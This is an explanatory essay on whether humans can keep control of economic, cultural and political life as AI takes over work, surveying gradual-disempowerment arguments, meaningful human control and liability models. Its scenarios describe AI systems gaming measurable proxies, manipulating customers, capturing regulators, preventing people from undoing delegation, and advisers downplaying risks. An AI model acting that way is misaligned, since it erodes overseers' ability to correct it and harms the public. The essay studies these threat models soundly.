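# Whether humans can keep control of parts of economic and social life as AI grows more capable

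## What does it mean for humans to control a sphere of activity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in fields that people used to run alone. Machine-learning models approve credit, moderate online content, find tumours in scans and steer robots in warehouses. Most debate about human control of AI concerns whether people can constrain, correct or switch off an AI system. Whether people still control the fields in which AI works is a separate question, and its answer can differ. For example, a court that uses no AI can lose control of its own proceedings if outsiders submit so much AI-generated evidence that it has no time to check it.

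A sphere is a field of activity with its own aims, rules and participants, such as medicine, finance or the courts. Its boundaries are usually vague. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that nobody can say exactly who belongs to mathematics, or whether retired mathematicians count, yet the field still produces theorems. They borrow a list from earlier work of seven domains in which humanity may most want control: technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals. An activity can fall into more than one of these domains, as a mortgage does by being both a market transaction and a set of legal rights.

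### Working, benefiting, controlling

A family that farms its own land does the work, eats the food and decides what to sow. In a large economy, different people fill these roles. A lorry driver delivers parcels but has no say over the prices. The customer benefits from the service. A shareholder may help choose the parcel company's directors without doing any of the delivery work.

It matters to distinguish participation, benefit and control because people readily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. If a hospital still employs doctors, humans participate in its work, and if its patients live longer, humans benefit from it. Neither fact shows whether humans control the hospital, which depends on who decides what it is for and whether those decisions take effect.

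In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, above all to build a good life. People suffer domination when someone holds illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation when they can no longer secure food, shelter, friendship or a meaningful life. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement when humans have no influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems seize power, but one of his observations applies more widely. An AI system could direct human labour simply by growing rich and hiring people, and the jobs might leave their daily lives intact or even improve them. Bales mostly sets aside whether this would be bad, but the workers would not be in control even if they benefited.

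### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Winning a lottery once does not count as control either, because the winner got lucky and could not reliably do it again.

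One definition of control distinguishes the *entity* that sets a goal (a person, a firm, a parliament) from the *system* it uses to reach that goal (a thermostat, a fleet of lorries, a ministry). The function f(g, s) equals "yes" when goal g is plausible and system s can reliably bring it about. An entity controls goal g if it has such a system available. It can therefore control a goal without controlling all of its sub-goals. For example, a delivery firm can get parcels to doors on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner.

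Control in this sense depends on four conditions. The first is that the entity can set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic, for example, may lose the holiday by not switching to a later flight. An organisation can lose the ability to change its goals through what it buys. A firm might install an expensive AI system built around this year's aims, then find it too costly next year to adapt the system to different ones.

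The system also needs a working control loop, in which it senses the state of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to find out what the intervention did. The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and regulation. Each part can fail while the others work. For example, a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to choose which routes to cut may decide and act competently but fail at sensing, because the data covers hardly any elderly passengers.

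A sound control loop still fails if it is too weak. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety in 1956: a system needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances that its environment produces. A heater that keeps a room warm in an ordinary winter fails to do so in a blizzard. Capacity also counts only if the system will actually use it in time, so a powerful heater fails too if its owner has capped its output to save fuel or if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year.

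Finally, the parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the whole, at least where those goals overlap. A driver's wish to learn the guitar, for example, doesn't affect the delivery firm. But when the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of accounts customers opened, staff opened fake ones, which met their own goals but not the bank's. Aligning goals in this way reduces capacity, because each rule that constrains a driver also removes some response the driver might have made to a closed road.

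Some social theorists deny that anyone can control a society. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that social systems follow their own internal logic and that outsiders can only perturb them. The reply, which seems right, is that someone whose perturbations reliably produce the results they wanted does control the system, imperfectly but meaningfully. A harder problem is that the definition lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". A population that gradually came to want only what its machines supplied would then count as having perfect control. Chin and colleagues can answer that such people have drifted from their higher ideals, but this answer works only if the ideals themselves don't change.

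### Meaningful human control

The older idea of "meaningful human control" can help clarify what control means here. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Campaigners demanded that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the principle, though few people could say what it meant.

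*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its philosophical account of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot do it fails the first condition, and a brainwashed person fails the second. The paper applies both conditions to people who act through machines.

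Their *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. They illustrate the condition with an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error by relying on the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow instead of the animal.

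Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This arrangement fails the condition even though no one intends any harm.

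Neither condition requires a human to pull the trigger. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide on every attack close to the moment it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can also exercise control from a distance, through planning and design, though they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough to do so. Human control also does not guarantee that a weapon is used ethically. A commander who knowingly picks an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable for that reason.

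Researchers have since applied the idea to civilian technology. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts meaningful human control with classic engineering theory, in which control is judged by the causal link between controller and machine. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with behavioural measurements in partly automated cars.

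The two accounts cover different failures of control. Suppose a power grid runs for years exactly as its operators wish, on software that no living person understands. The operators are in control by the test of setting and reaching goals, but not by the tracing condition. Now suppose a commander's only missile meets both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, but the commander loses the battle because there is no second missile. The commander then fails the test of reaching goals. Control of a whole sphere requires what both accounts describe. Humans have meaningful control of it when they can set and change its aims and reliably bring about what they chose; a formal right to approve is not enough. The test of ownership also helps with the population whose wants the machines have shaped, since aims produced by manipulation are not people's own, though it is hard to say where persuasion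 ends and manipulation begins.

### The right to decide and the actual decision

Economists have a precise account of how a right to approve becomes empty. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first. By making an effort, the superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. An uninformed superior could still overrule her subordinate, but only by picking blind, and some of the projects are disasters. So she signs what he proposes. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures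 how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the superior makes one decision in ten on her own knowledge. The subordinate's proposal goes through in 81 per cent of cases, and in the remaining 9 per cent neither of them knows enough to act. The superior has hardly any control, but she has little reason to complain because she still gets about three quarters of what perfect knowledge would have brought her.

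On this account, rubber-stamping is the best an uninformed person can do, not a sign of laziness. Overload and urgency make it more common, and Aghion and Tirole see it at every level of the firm, from executives who approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny to shareholders with little control over their directors. They were writing about people, but α can also fall below 1 for a software model, which has no career to advance, whenever the target that engineers trained it on differs from what the superior wants. There is little research on how this works in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

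A marketing disaster at Starbucks Korea shows how little scrutiny human approval can involve. In May 2026, the company promoted a tumbler with a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. As Chin and colleagues recount, the offending slogan reportedly came from a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval.

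Descriptions of AI oversight usually locate the human relative to a "loop". A human *in the loop* contributes something the process needs to reach a decision. A human *on the loop* watches a process that makes decisions on its own by default, and can veto, modify or stop them; *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes this role as purely corrective. When humans are *out of the loop*, nobody can step in while the system runs. These terms describe a person's position in a causal chain, which is not enough to establish that the person has control. For example, a soldier whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an AI agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, it is merely notifying the human.

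*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the human in the loop two functions, which are to spot and correct misbehaviour and to be accountable for harm. A person who can no longer spot misbehaviour can still be held accountable, so the role may remain long after it has stopped being a check on the system.

### Levels and holders

Control has levels, from single decisions, to policies that settle whole classes of decisions, to the purpose behind those policies. A machine can serve one level and fail another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft now, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly while missing the distal ones.

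Losing control at one level may or may not lead to losing it at others, and the outcome can depend on how much control has already been lost. Sometimes people do well to give up control at a lower level. A manager who dictates every step to a researcher, for example, will probably not get good research. But people who set policy without seeing individual decisions depend on reports about them. If the machine that makes the decisions also writes the reports, those people have no independent way to check what it is doing.

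Saying that "humans are in control" does not specify which humans. Chin and colleagues distinguish individuals, coordinated groups such as firms and governments, and humanity as a whole. No central body sets humanity's goals, but humanity has occasionally exercised control, as when it noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the gases responsible, and carried out the ban. By Bales's measure, a world ruled by one human dictator with obedient machines would not count as disenfranchised, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. Yet nearly everyone in that world would have lost control. A government can similarly strengthen its control at its citizens' expense. Everyone can also lose control at once, as when many firms rely on the same AI supplier and its service fails.

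### A bank that lends by machine

At a hypothetical bank, an AI model scores each loan application and recommends whether to approve it, a loan officer signs the decision, and a board of directors sets the lending policy. The board wants to keep losses low and to finance small firms in the bank's region.

The board, not the officer, sets the bank's goals, but whether it can change them in practice depends on who can alter the model. Suppose the board decides to lend more to firms under two years old. If the bank's engineers can retrain the model and test the result within weeks, the board can carry out its decision. But if an outside vendor owns the model and will not alter it, the decision has no effect on lending.

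In this loop, the model does the sensing and most of the deciding, and the signature releases the money. The board runs a slower loop using quarterly figures, but loans can go bad years after the bank grants them. The figures also leave out defaults by firms the bank turned away, so the board cannot tell which of those firms would have repaid. The bank could find out by granting loans to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and tracking their repayments.

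The loan officer loses capacity first. Once applications arrive faster than he can read them, he cannot control individual loans, whatever the rules permit. A recession tests the board's capacity, because old repayment records stop predicting new repayments and the bank needs to have kept people who can judge a firm without the model. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant and shrank its workforce, then resumed hiring after conceding that it had gone too far.

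The goals of the parts also do not automatically match each other or what the board wanted. Engineers train the model to predict default, while the bank might pay the officer by the number of loans closed. A model used only to avoid defaults will tend to deny credit to the youngest firms, and an officer on commission has little reason to question a doubtful approval.

Tracking can fail without anyone noticing. The model may have learnt to favour firms with an old telephone number, much as an image classifier may identify wolves by the snow behind them. This does no harm as long as firms with old numbers are also sound. The model may also serve the proximal reason, avoiding a bad debt, without accounting for the distal one, keeping the region's small firms alive. Tracing fails much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described for weapons. The engineers know where the model is weak but assume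 that the officers will catch its mistakes, while the officers sign the loans assuming that the engineers have made sure the model works.

The loan officer has formal authority over each loan, but the model's output settles nearly every case, so no human controls individual decisions even though one is in the loop. The board has formal authority over policy, but it has real authority only to the extent that it can learn what the model does from someone other than the model's supplier and get the model changed. The owners decide the bank's purpose, within limits that legislators set and voters can slowly change, while the borrowers benefit but have no control at any of these levels.

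Suppose the bank dismisses the loan officer, spends the salary on auditors who re-examine a random sample of loans, and provides its board with engineers who can retrain the model. Fewer humans take part in the lending, but they control it better than before. If the bank instead hires ten times as many officers and lets the vendor's default settings stand as policy, humans do plenty of work but have very little control over the lending.

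All of these failures can happen without the model disobeying. If rivals lend faster and more cheaply with fewer people, the board may keep all its rights but have fewer and fewer occasions to use them. This would be a small case of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without any AI revolt. The question for each sphere is therefore which people, if any, can still set and change its aims, and reliably bring about what they chose, once machines do most of its work.

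## Why might human control fade even if AI systems do as they are told?

Some researchers think that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and politics much as the bank's board could lose its influence over lending. For this to happen, they argue, it is enough that people and firms who hand more decisions to AI keep doing better than those who hand over fewer, until humans decide little that matters. The argument developed between 2019 and 2025, and its early versions relied more on AI being faulty than the later ones do.

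### Measured targets and competing firms

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find the ones that get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use this method to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because it has no quick way to measure success. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning increases the advantage of easily measured goals, because it lets people search through vastly more strategies for achieving them.

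People then have to govern through proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit stands in for value to customers, and a fall in complaints stands in for safe streets. These proxies work for a while, but eventually the easiest way to raise profit is to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and the easiest way to cut complaints is to suppress them. People notice and fix the rules until the fixes become too complicated for them, and then they hand that work to AI systems too, again with a measurable target. Investors still own their companies on paper, but their advisers mostly persuade them that they are having an effect on the world. Because people do get richer for some time, even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

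Christiano meant this scenario to show what happens if researchers fail to build systems that try to do what their users mean. The systems do as they are told only in the literal sense that they pursue the target. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said people could not simply change their minds after delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

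In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competition drives the loss of human control. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one. In his main story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that adopt it strike deals faster, and the others fall behind or copy them. Automated companies in materials, construction and manufacturing begin trading with one another until they need nothing from human-run firms. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies have done any harm. The companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually, the companies use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

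Critch tells several versions of the story, in which different actors take different steps but the outcome is the same. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from companies, then loosen their rules when less regulated countries boom. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which means that the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In Critch's story, competition acts as a control loop in the cybernetic sense, removing slower ways of producing things, including human ones, though nobody chose that goal. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough,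 and that someone would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Critch's story has a gap, though, because its machines, like Christiano's, seem to fall somewhat short of what their owners want. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would presumably stop before it used up their drinking water, but the companies in the story pursue something like maximum production, and their real objectives lie in networks of parameters that nobody can read.

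### Six claims about institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to do without that assumption. They hold that humans could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its designer's intentions. Their case consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
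2. People keep these institutions on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If the institutions come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans ever did.
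5. The institutions depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If many of them drift together, humans may end up unable to command resources or influence events, which could lead to extinction.

The argument relies on a distinction between explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment covers everything people do deliberately to make an institution serve them, such as voting, campaigning or buying from a competitor. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A mining company has a reason to keep its miners alive and willing to work, even if its director doesn't care about them. An official who orders something cruel needs clerks to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, leak the order or work very slowly. This protection is easy to overlook because every large society has had it.

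Some of the ways people influence society depend on demand for their labour. Most people shop with money they earned by working, so consumer choice rests partly on that demand. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. If AI reduced the need for human labour, citizens could keep every legal right to vote, strike and shop while those rights gave them less and less influence.

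One objection is that institutions have often treated people badly even when they needed them. Slave plantations, for example, depended completely on human labour. The implicit alignment that comes from needing people therefore gives them only limited leverage, which they may use badly or lose through violence. But the argument requires only that people would be worse off without that leverage, not that it always worked.

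### How work and skill leave human hands

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main reason humans lose control of the economy. A firm that replaces an employee with a faster, cheaper AI system wins customers, and its rivals have to do the same or shrink. This applies to decisions as much as to tasks, since a manager who takes two days to consider an offer will lose the deal to a system that answers in a second.

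AI labour is also easy to copy. A country that wants 10,000 more radiologists has to wait many years for them to qualify, while a hospital group with one good radiology model can run 10,000 copies as soon as it has the computing capacity. Regulation may give AI a further advantage. Legislators wrote most employment law with human employees in mind, so a firm owes payroll tax, sick pay and notice of dismissal for a person but not for software. Legislators can take years to remove such a difference.

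People may also stop investing in human skill well before machines can replace it. A student who expects translation to disappear as a career won't spend five years preparing for it. A firm that plans to automate the work of its junior analysts stops hiring them, and ten years later it has no senior analysts. This can happen even if the AI turns out worse than expected. The lost skill may matter more for control than the lost wages, because the people who would have learned the work could also have checked the AI's output.

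Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, humans have a shrinking share of economic influence, though they may be richer and healthier than ever. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, while absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Relative disempowerment doesn't automatically become absolute, because a small share of an enormous economy could still feed everyone if humans had some way to keep that share. Whether ownership or the vote would let them keep it is a separate question.

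### Culture without human limits

On this account, culture evolves as people copy some songs, beliefs and habits and drop others. Until now, it has spread only through human minds and bodies. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them, or at least to leave them poorer and weaker than their neighbours. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of the paper but thinks this is a great point. Cultures have always had to keep people alive so that they could produce. If machines did the work instead, an ideology hostile to human life could spread without weakening the group that adopted it.

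AI systems could also take over much of the work of making, selecting and discussing culture. For example, a lonely man might turn every evening to an AI companion that is always patient and available. His friends are sometimes tired or want help themselves, so they may come to seem like hard work by comparison, and he may see less of them. The companion always does what he asks, but after a few years he may want things he wouldn't once have chosen to want.

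Davidson replies that even if AI dominates the supply of culture, humans with money would still dominate the demand. The next generation would see that people exploited by AI did badly and lost status while others flourished, and would copy those who flourished. This argument may hold for obvious harms such as gambling debts, but it is weaker where the harm takes decades to show or where the culture in question also shapes people's idea of flourishing.

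### A market with and without human approval

The economic argument is easier to judge with numbers. Take an invented market in which firms that require a human to approve every important decision make 90 per cent of sales. They grow by 5 per cent a year. Their rivals let AI systems decide and grow by 15 per cent. If total sales start at 100, the share of the firms with human approval after *t* years is

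90 × 1.05^t ÷ (90 × 1.05^t + 10 × 1.15^t).

| Year | Sales with human approval | Sales without it | Share with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 40 | 78% |
| 24 | 290 | 286 | 50% |
| 30 | 389 | 662 | 37% |

The first decade looks harmless, because firms that keep human approval still hold nearly four-fifths of the market and their sales have grown by more than 60 per cent. By year 30 these firms sell over four times as much as at the start, but firms without human approval do most of the business. This is relative disempowerment, and it happens even though every machine in the example has done what its owners asked.

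But the example assumes a growth gap of ten percentage points that lasts for three decades, and one reason to doubt this is that mistakes cost money. Suppose that decisions made without human approval cause outsiders losses worth 12 per cent of the firms' sales each year, while those made with approval cause losses worth 2 per cent. Suppose also that each per cent of sales paid in damages cuts growth by one percentage point. If outsiders bear the losses, the table doesn't change. If courts make the firms pay in full, both groups grow by 3 per cent a year and the share with human approval stays at 90 per cent.

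In practice, courts don't make firms pay for all the harm they cause. If firms pay for half of it, those with human approval grow by 4 per cent a year and those without by 9 per cent, and the firms with approval fall to half the market after about 47 years instead of 24. In general, liability closes the growth gap only if the harm that approval prevents, multiplied by the fraction of harm that firms pay for, is at least ten per cent of sales.

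Past races suggest that regulation can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the examples of American steamboats, meatpacking, mining and garment factories, where companies competed this way until regulation made them bear costs that had fallen on others. Among developers of self-driving cars, caution has even been a competitive advantage. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

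Social media had the opposite outcome. When a car hits someone, it is fairly easy to establish what went wrong, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and to whom. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on these algorithms, and regulators were slow to react. In terms of the example, the fraction of the harm that social media firms paid for was close to zero.

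Another weakness of liability as a support for human control is that it rewards firms for preventing harm, whether a human or a machine prevents it. If AI systems improve until unapproved decisions cause harm worth only 3 per cent of sales, against 2 per cent with human approval, then even with perfect courts, firms without approval grow at 12 per cent and firms with it at 3 per cent. The firms with approval fall to half the market in about 26 years. Waymo won its race with cars that have no driver. The threat of losing a licence kept public authorities in control of policy, because they could decide whether such cars used the roads, but it gave nobody a reason to put a human back behind the wheel.

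The argument that human control might fade even if AI systems do as they are told rests on the assumption that leaving humans out stays profitable after firms have paid for their mistakes. This is doubtful where AI is unreliable and courts work well. It becomes more plausible as AI grows more reliable, and it is already plausible where nobody can trace the harm to its source.

### Slow adoption and other kinds of control

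Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the picture more broadly because they regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades and through institutions that have time to adapt. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it showed up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Organisations adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Among about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious tool, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, seemed to do well in its developers' own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

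They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is more than two years old and a poor guide to how much people use AI now, though the argument from history has held up better.

Slow adoption greatly delays the loss of human control but doesn't change the direction. If the firms without human approval grew by 7 per cent a year instead of 15, they would need about 116 years to take half the market. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it resembles past technologies. Electricity also took decades to spread, but it could not make a factory's management decisions.

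Narayanan and Kapoor argue more persuasively that human control does not depend on a person approving every AI decision. They agree that requiring such approval would usually fail, because the person would approve decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor would win. People can instead audit a system before and during its use, have it refer uncertain cases to a person, restrict its access to what the task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such oversight and of specifying what the machines should do, much as many factory workers now supervise machines instead of shaping metal by hand.

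The table measures how quickly one method of control, human approval, disappears from the market, so it can't show that human control as a whole disappears. By year 30, 63 per cent of sales happen without human approval, but some of the faster firms may still have auditors and directors who can change what their systems aim at. The bank that replaced its loan officer with auditors was one such case.

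Narayanan and Kapoor predict that markets will mostly preserve oversight by themselves, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the resulting risks to deter them. This deterrent weakens as AI becomes more reliable, for the same reason that liability does. A firm that employs auditors to prevent expensive mistakes will employ fewer when there are fewer mistakes to prevent, even if the auditors are the only people who know what the system is doing.

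The two sides disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their subject as the medium-term future, and they say in their original essay that they don't know what comes afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a time when machines outcompete humans in almost every role, including that of overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the medium term, and Kulveit and colleagues about a later period.

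### Would people resist?

The argument so far assumes that people would watch their share fall for thirty years and do nothing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this assumption in the work of Kulveit and colleagues and in a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He observes that their feedback loops make matters worse and hardly any counteract the decline. Societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

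Jedlička also doubts that events would run the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, so he thinks a loss of control that is both global and permanent is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they *expect* extremely powerful AI, possibly before it exists, and that is large enough to redirect its development. In the invented market, voters might make human approval compulsory in year eight.

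Jedlička himself raises some of the objections to this argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacked, and that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before anything interrupts it. He also expects people who earn their living from AI to form a bloc that defends it, which would be another feedback loop making matters worse. Christiano had already considered countries that slow down, and expected them to fall behind economically and militarily. The writers' strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear.

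Resistance probably has the best chance of succeeding while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist, but at that stage the losses are still small and easy to dismiss. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict; they mostly assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolution. A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* also asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence. But Jedlička does not specify when his own mechanisms would be strong enough to matter. He shows that a smooth decline is only one of several possible paths but gives little basis for judging how likely it is.

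### Would decision-makers notice?

Davidson raises a different difficulty, which is that he cannot see how the few people at the top would lose their influence, even if most people lost theirs. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If AI systems do as they are told, these people can have brilliant and truthful advisers who will warn them well before they lose control. Other participants in the forum debate made the same point about institutions in general. A leader can ask an AI system how a proposed arrangement would affect his power and choose another if he dislikes the answer, even if he has no concern for the public good. The leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes bargains easier to keep, and AI could help them negotiate.

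Davidson guesses that *all* humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a handful of people holding extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned machines might be wise, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. His estimate offers most people little comfort, because they would also lose control if a few people held extreme power, as in Bales's example of a dictator with obedient machines.

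He also tries to build the best case against his own view, which depends on whether people want the truth. Suppose about 20 companies compete to sell AI, and customers gain money and status by handing more over to it. People tend to adopt beliefs that justify what already benefits them, so these customers might come to resent systems that warn them about distant risks. They might prefer systems that play down those risks but are accurate about everything that can be checked. A minority would still buy truthful advice, and the rest would take its warnings as an attack on their status.

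In the forum debate, *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors answered more directly that taking advice takes time. If AI systems can simulate a week of human meetings in seconds, an organisation that waits for its humans to reach an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. They imagine two teams of humans and AI systems, of which only the more powerful will survive. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Those in team B ask for the same but insist on remaining in charge. The co-authors predict that team A will survive, but that its humans will no longer be in control.

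Critics reply that the example assumes its conclusion by letting only one team survive. They also think that B's condition might put it at almost no disadvantage. B's AI could compete as hard as A's, keep its humans safe and fed for a trivial sum, and let them decide later what to do with the winnings. Making sure that an AI system can be trusted to do this might delay B by a month, but B would face this delay only once.

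Keeping humans in charge reduces a firm's market share much more if the loss recurs than if it happens once. If the firms in the hypothetical market lost a tenth of their sales once by keeping humans in charge and then grew as fast as their rivals, their share would drop from 90 to 89 per cent and stay there. Defenders of the argument expect the loss to recur, because every new AI system needs checking and a firm that skips the checks will always be ahead. They imagine an obedient, honest AI that tells its owner it can build a successor that would beat the competition and has a 90 per cent chance of being just as trustworthy. An owner who fears bankruptcy might well accept. If the risks are independent, an owner who accepts seven such offers in a row has a 48 per cent chance of still having a system that does as it is told.

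## Which activities can AI still not do?

Competition can only push people out of work that machines can do. If every sphere contained some task that AI could not do, firms that left humans out would do that task badly, and the human share of the market would stop falling. Technical limits are therefore one thing that might help humans keep control.

There are few computer tasks that AI still cannot do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds the remaining gaps hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His judgement does not cover physical work, dealing with other people, or most whole jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

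### Earlier lists of safe work

Economists have listed work they thought was safe from automation before, and parts of those lists have proved wrong. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that turning left across oncoming traffic was too complicated to write down as rules for a computer. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on California roads.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne were more systematic in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgements from nine ratings of the skills each occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, over perhaps a decade or two. The nine ratings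 covered three kinds of ability that they considered hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

The model estimated the probability of automation at 4 per cent for applications software developers and fine artists, 5 per cent for mathematicians, 89 per cent for taxi drivers and 96 per cent for restaurant cooks. Thirteen years later, restaurants still need cooks, while AI does much of the work that the model rated safest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completes 99.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software-engineering tasks from public projects, according to the testing organisation Scale Labs. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. AI models also produce logos,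 advertisements and sound effects that a paying client would accept.

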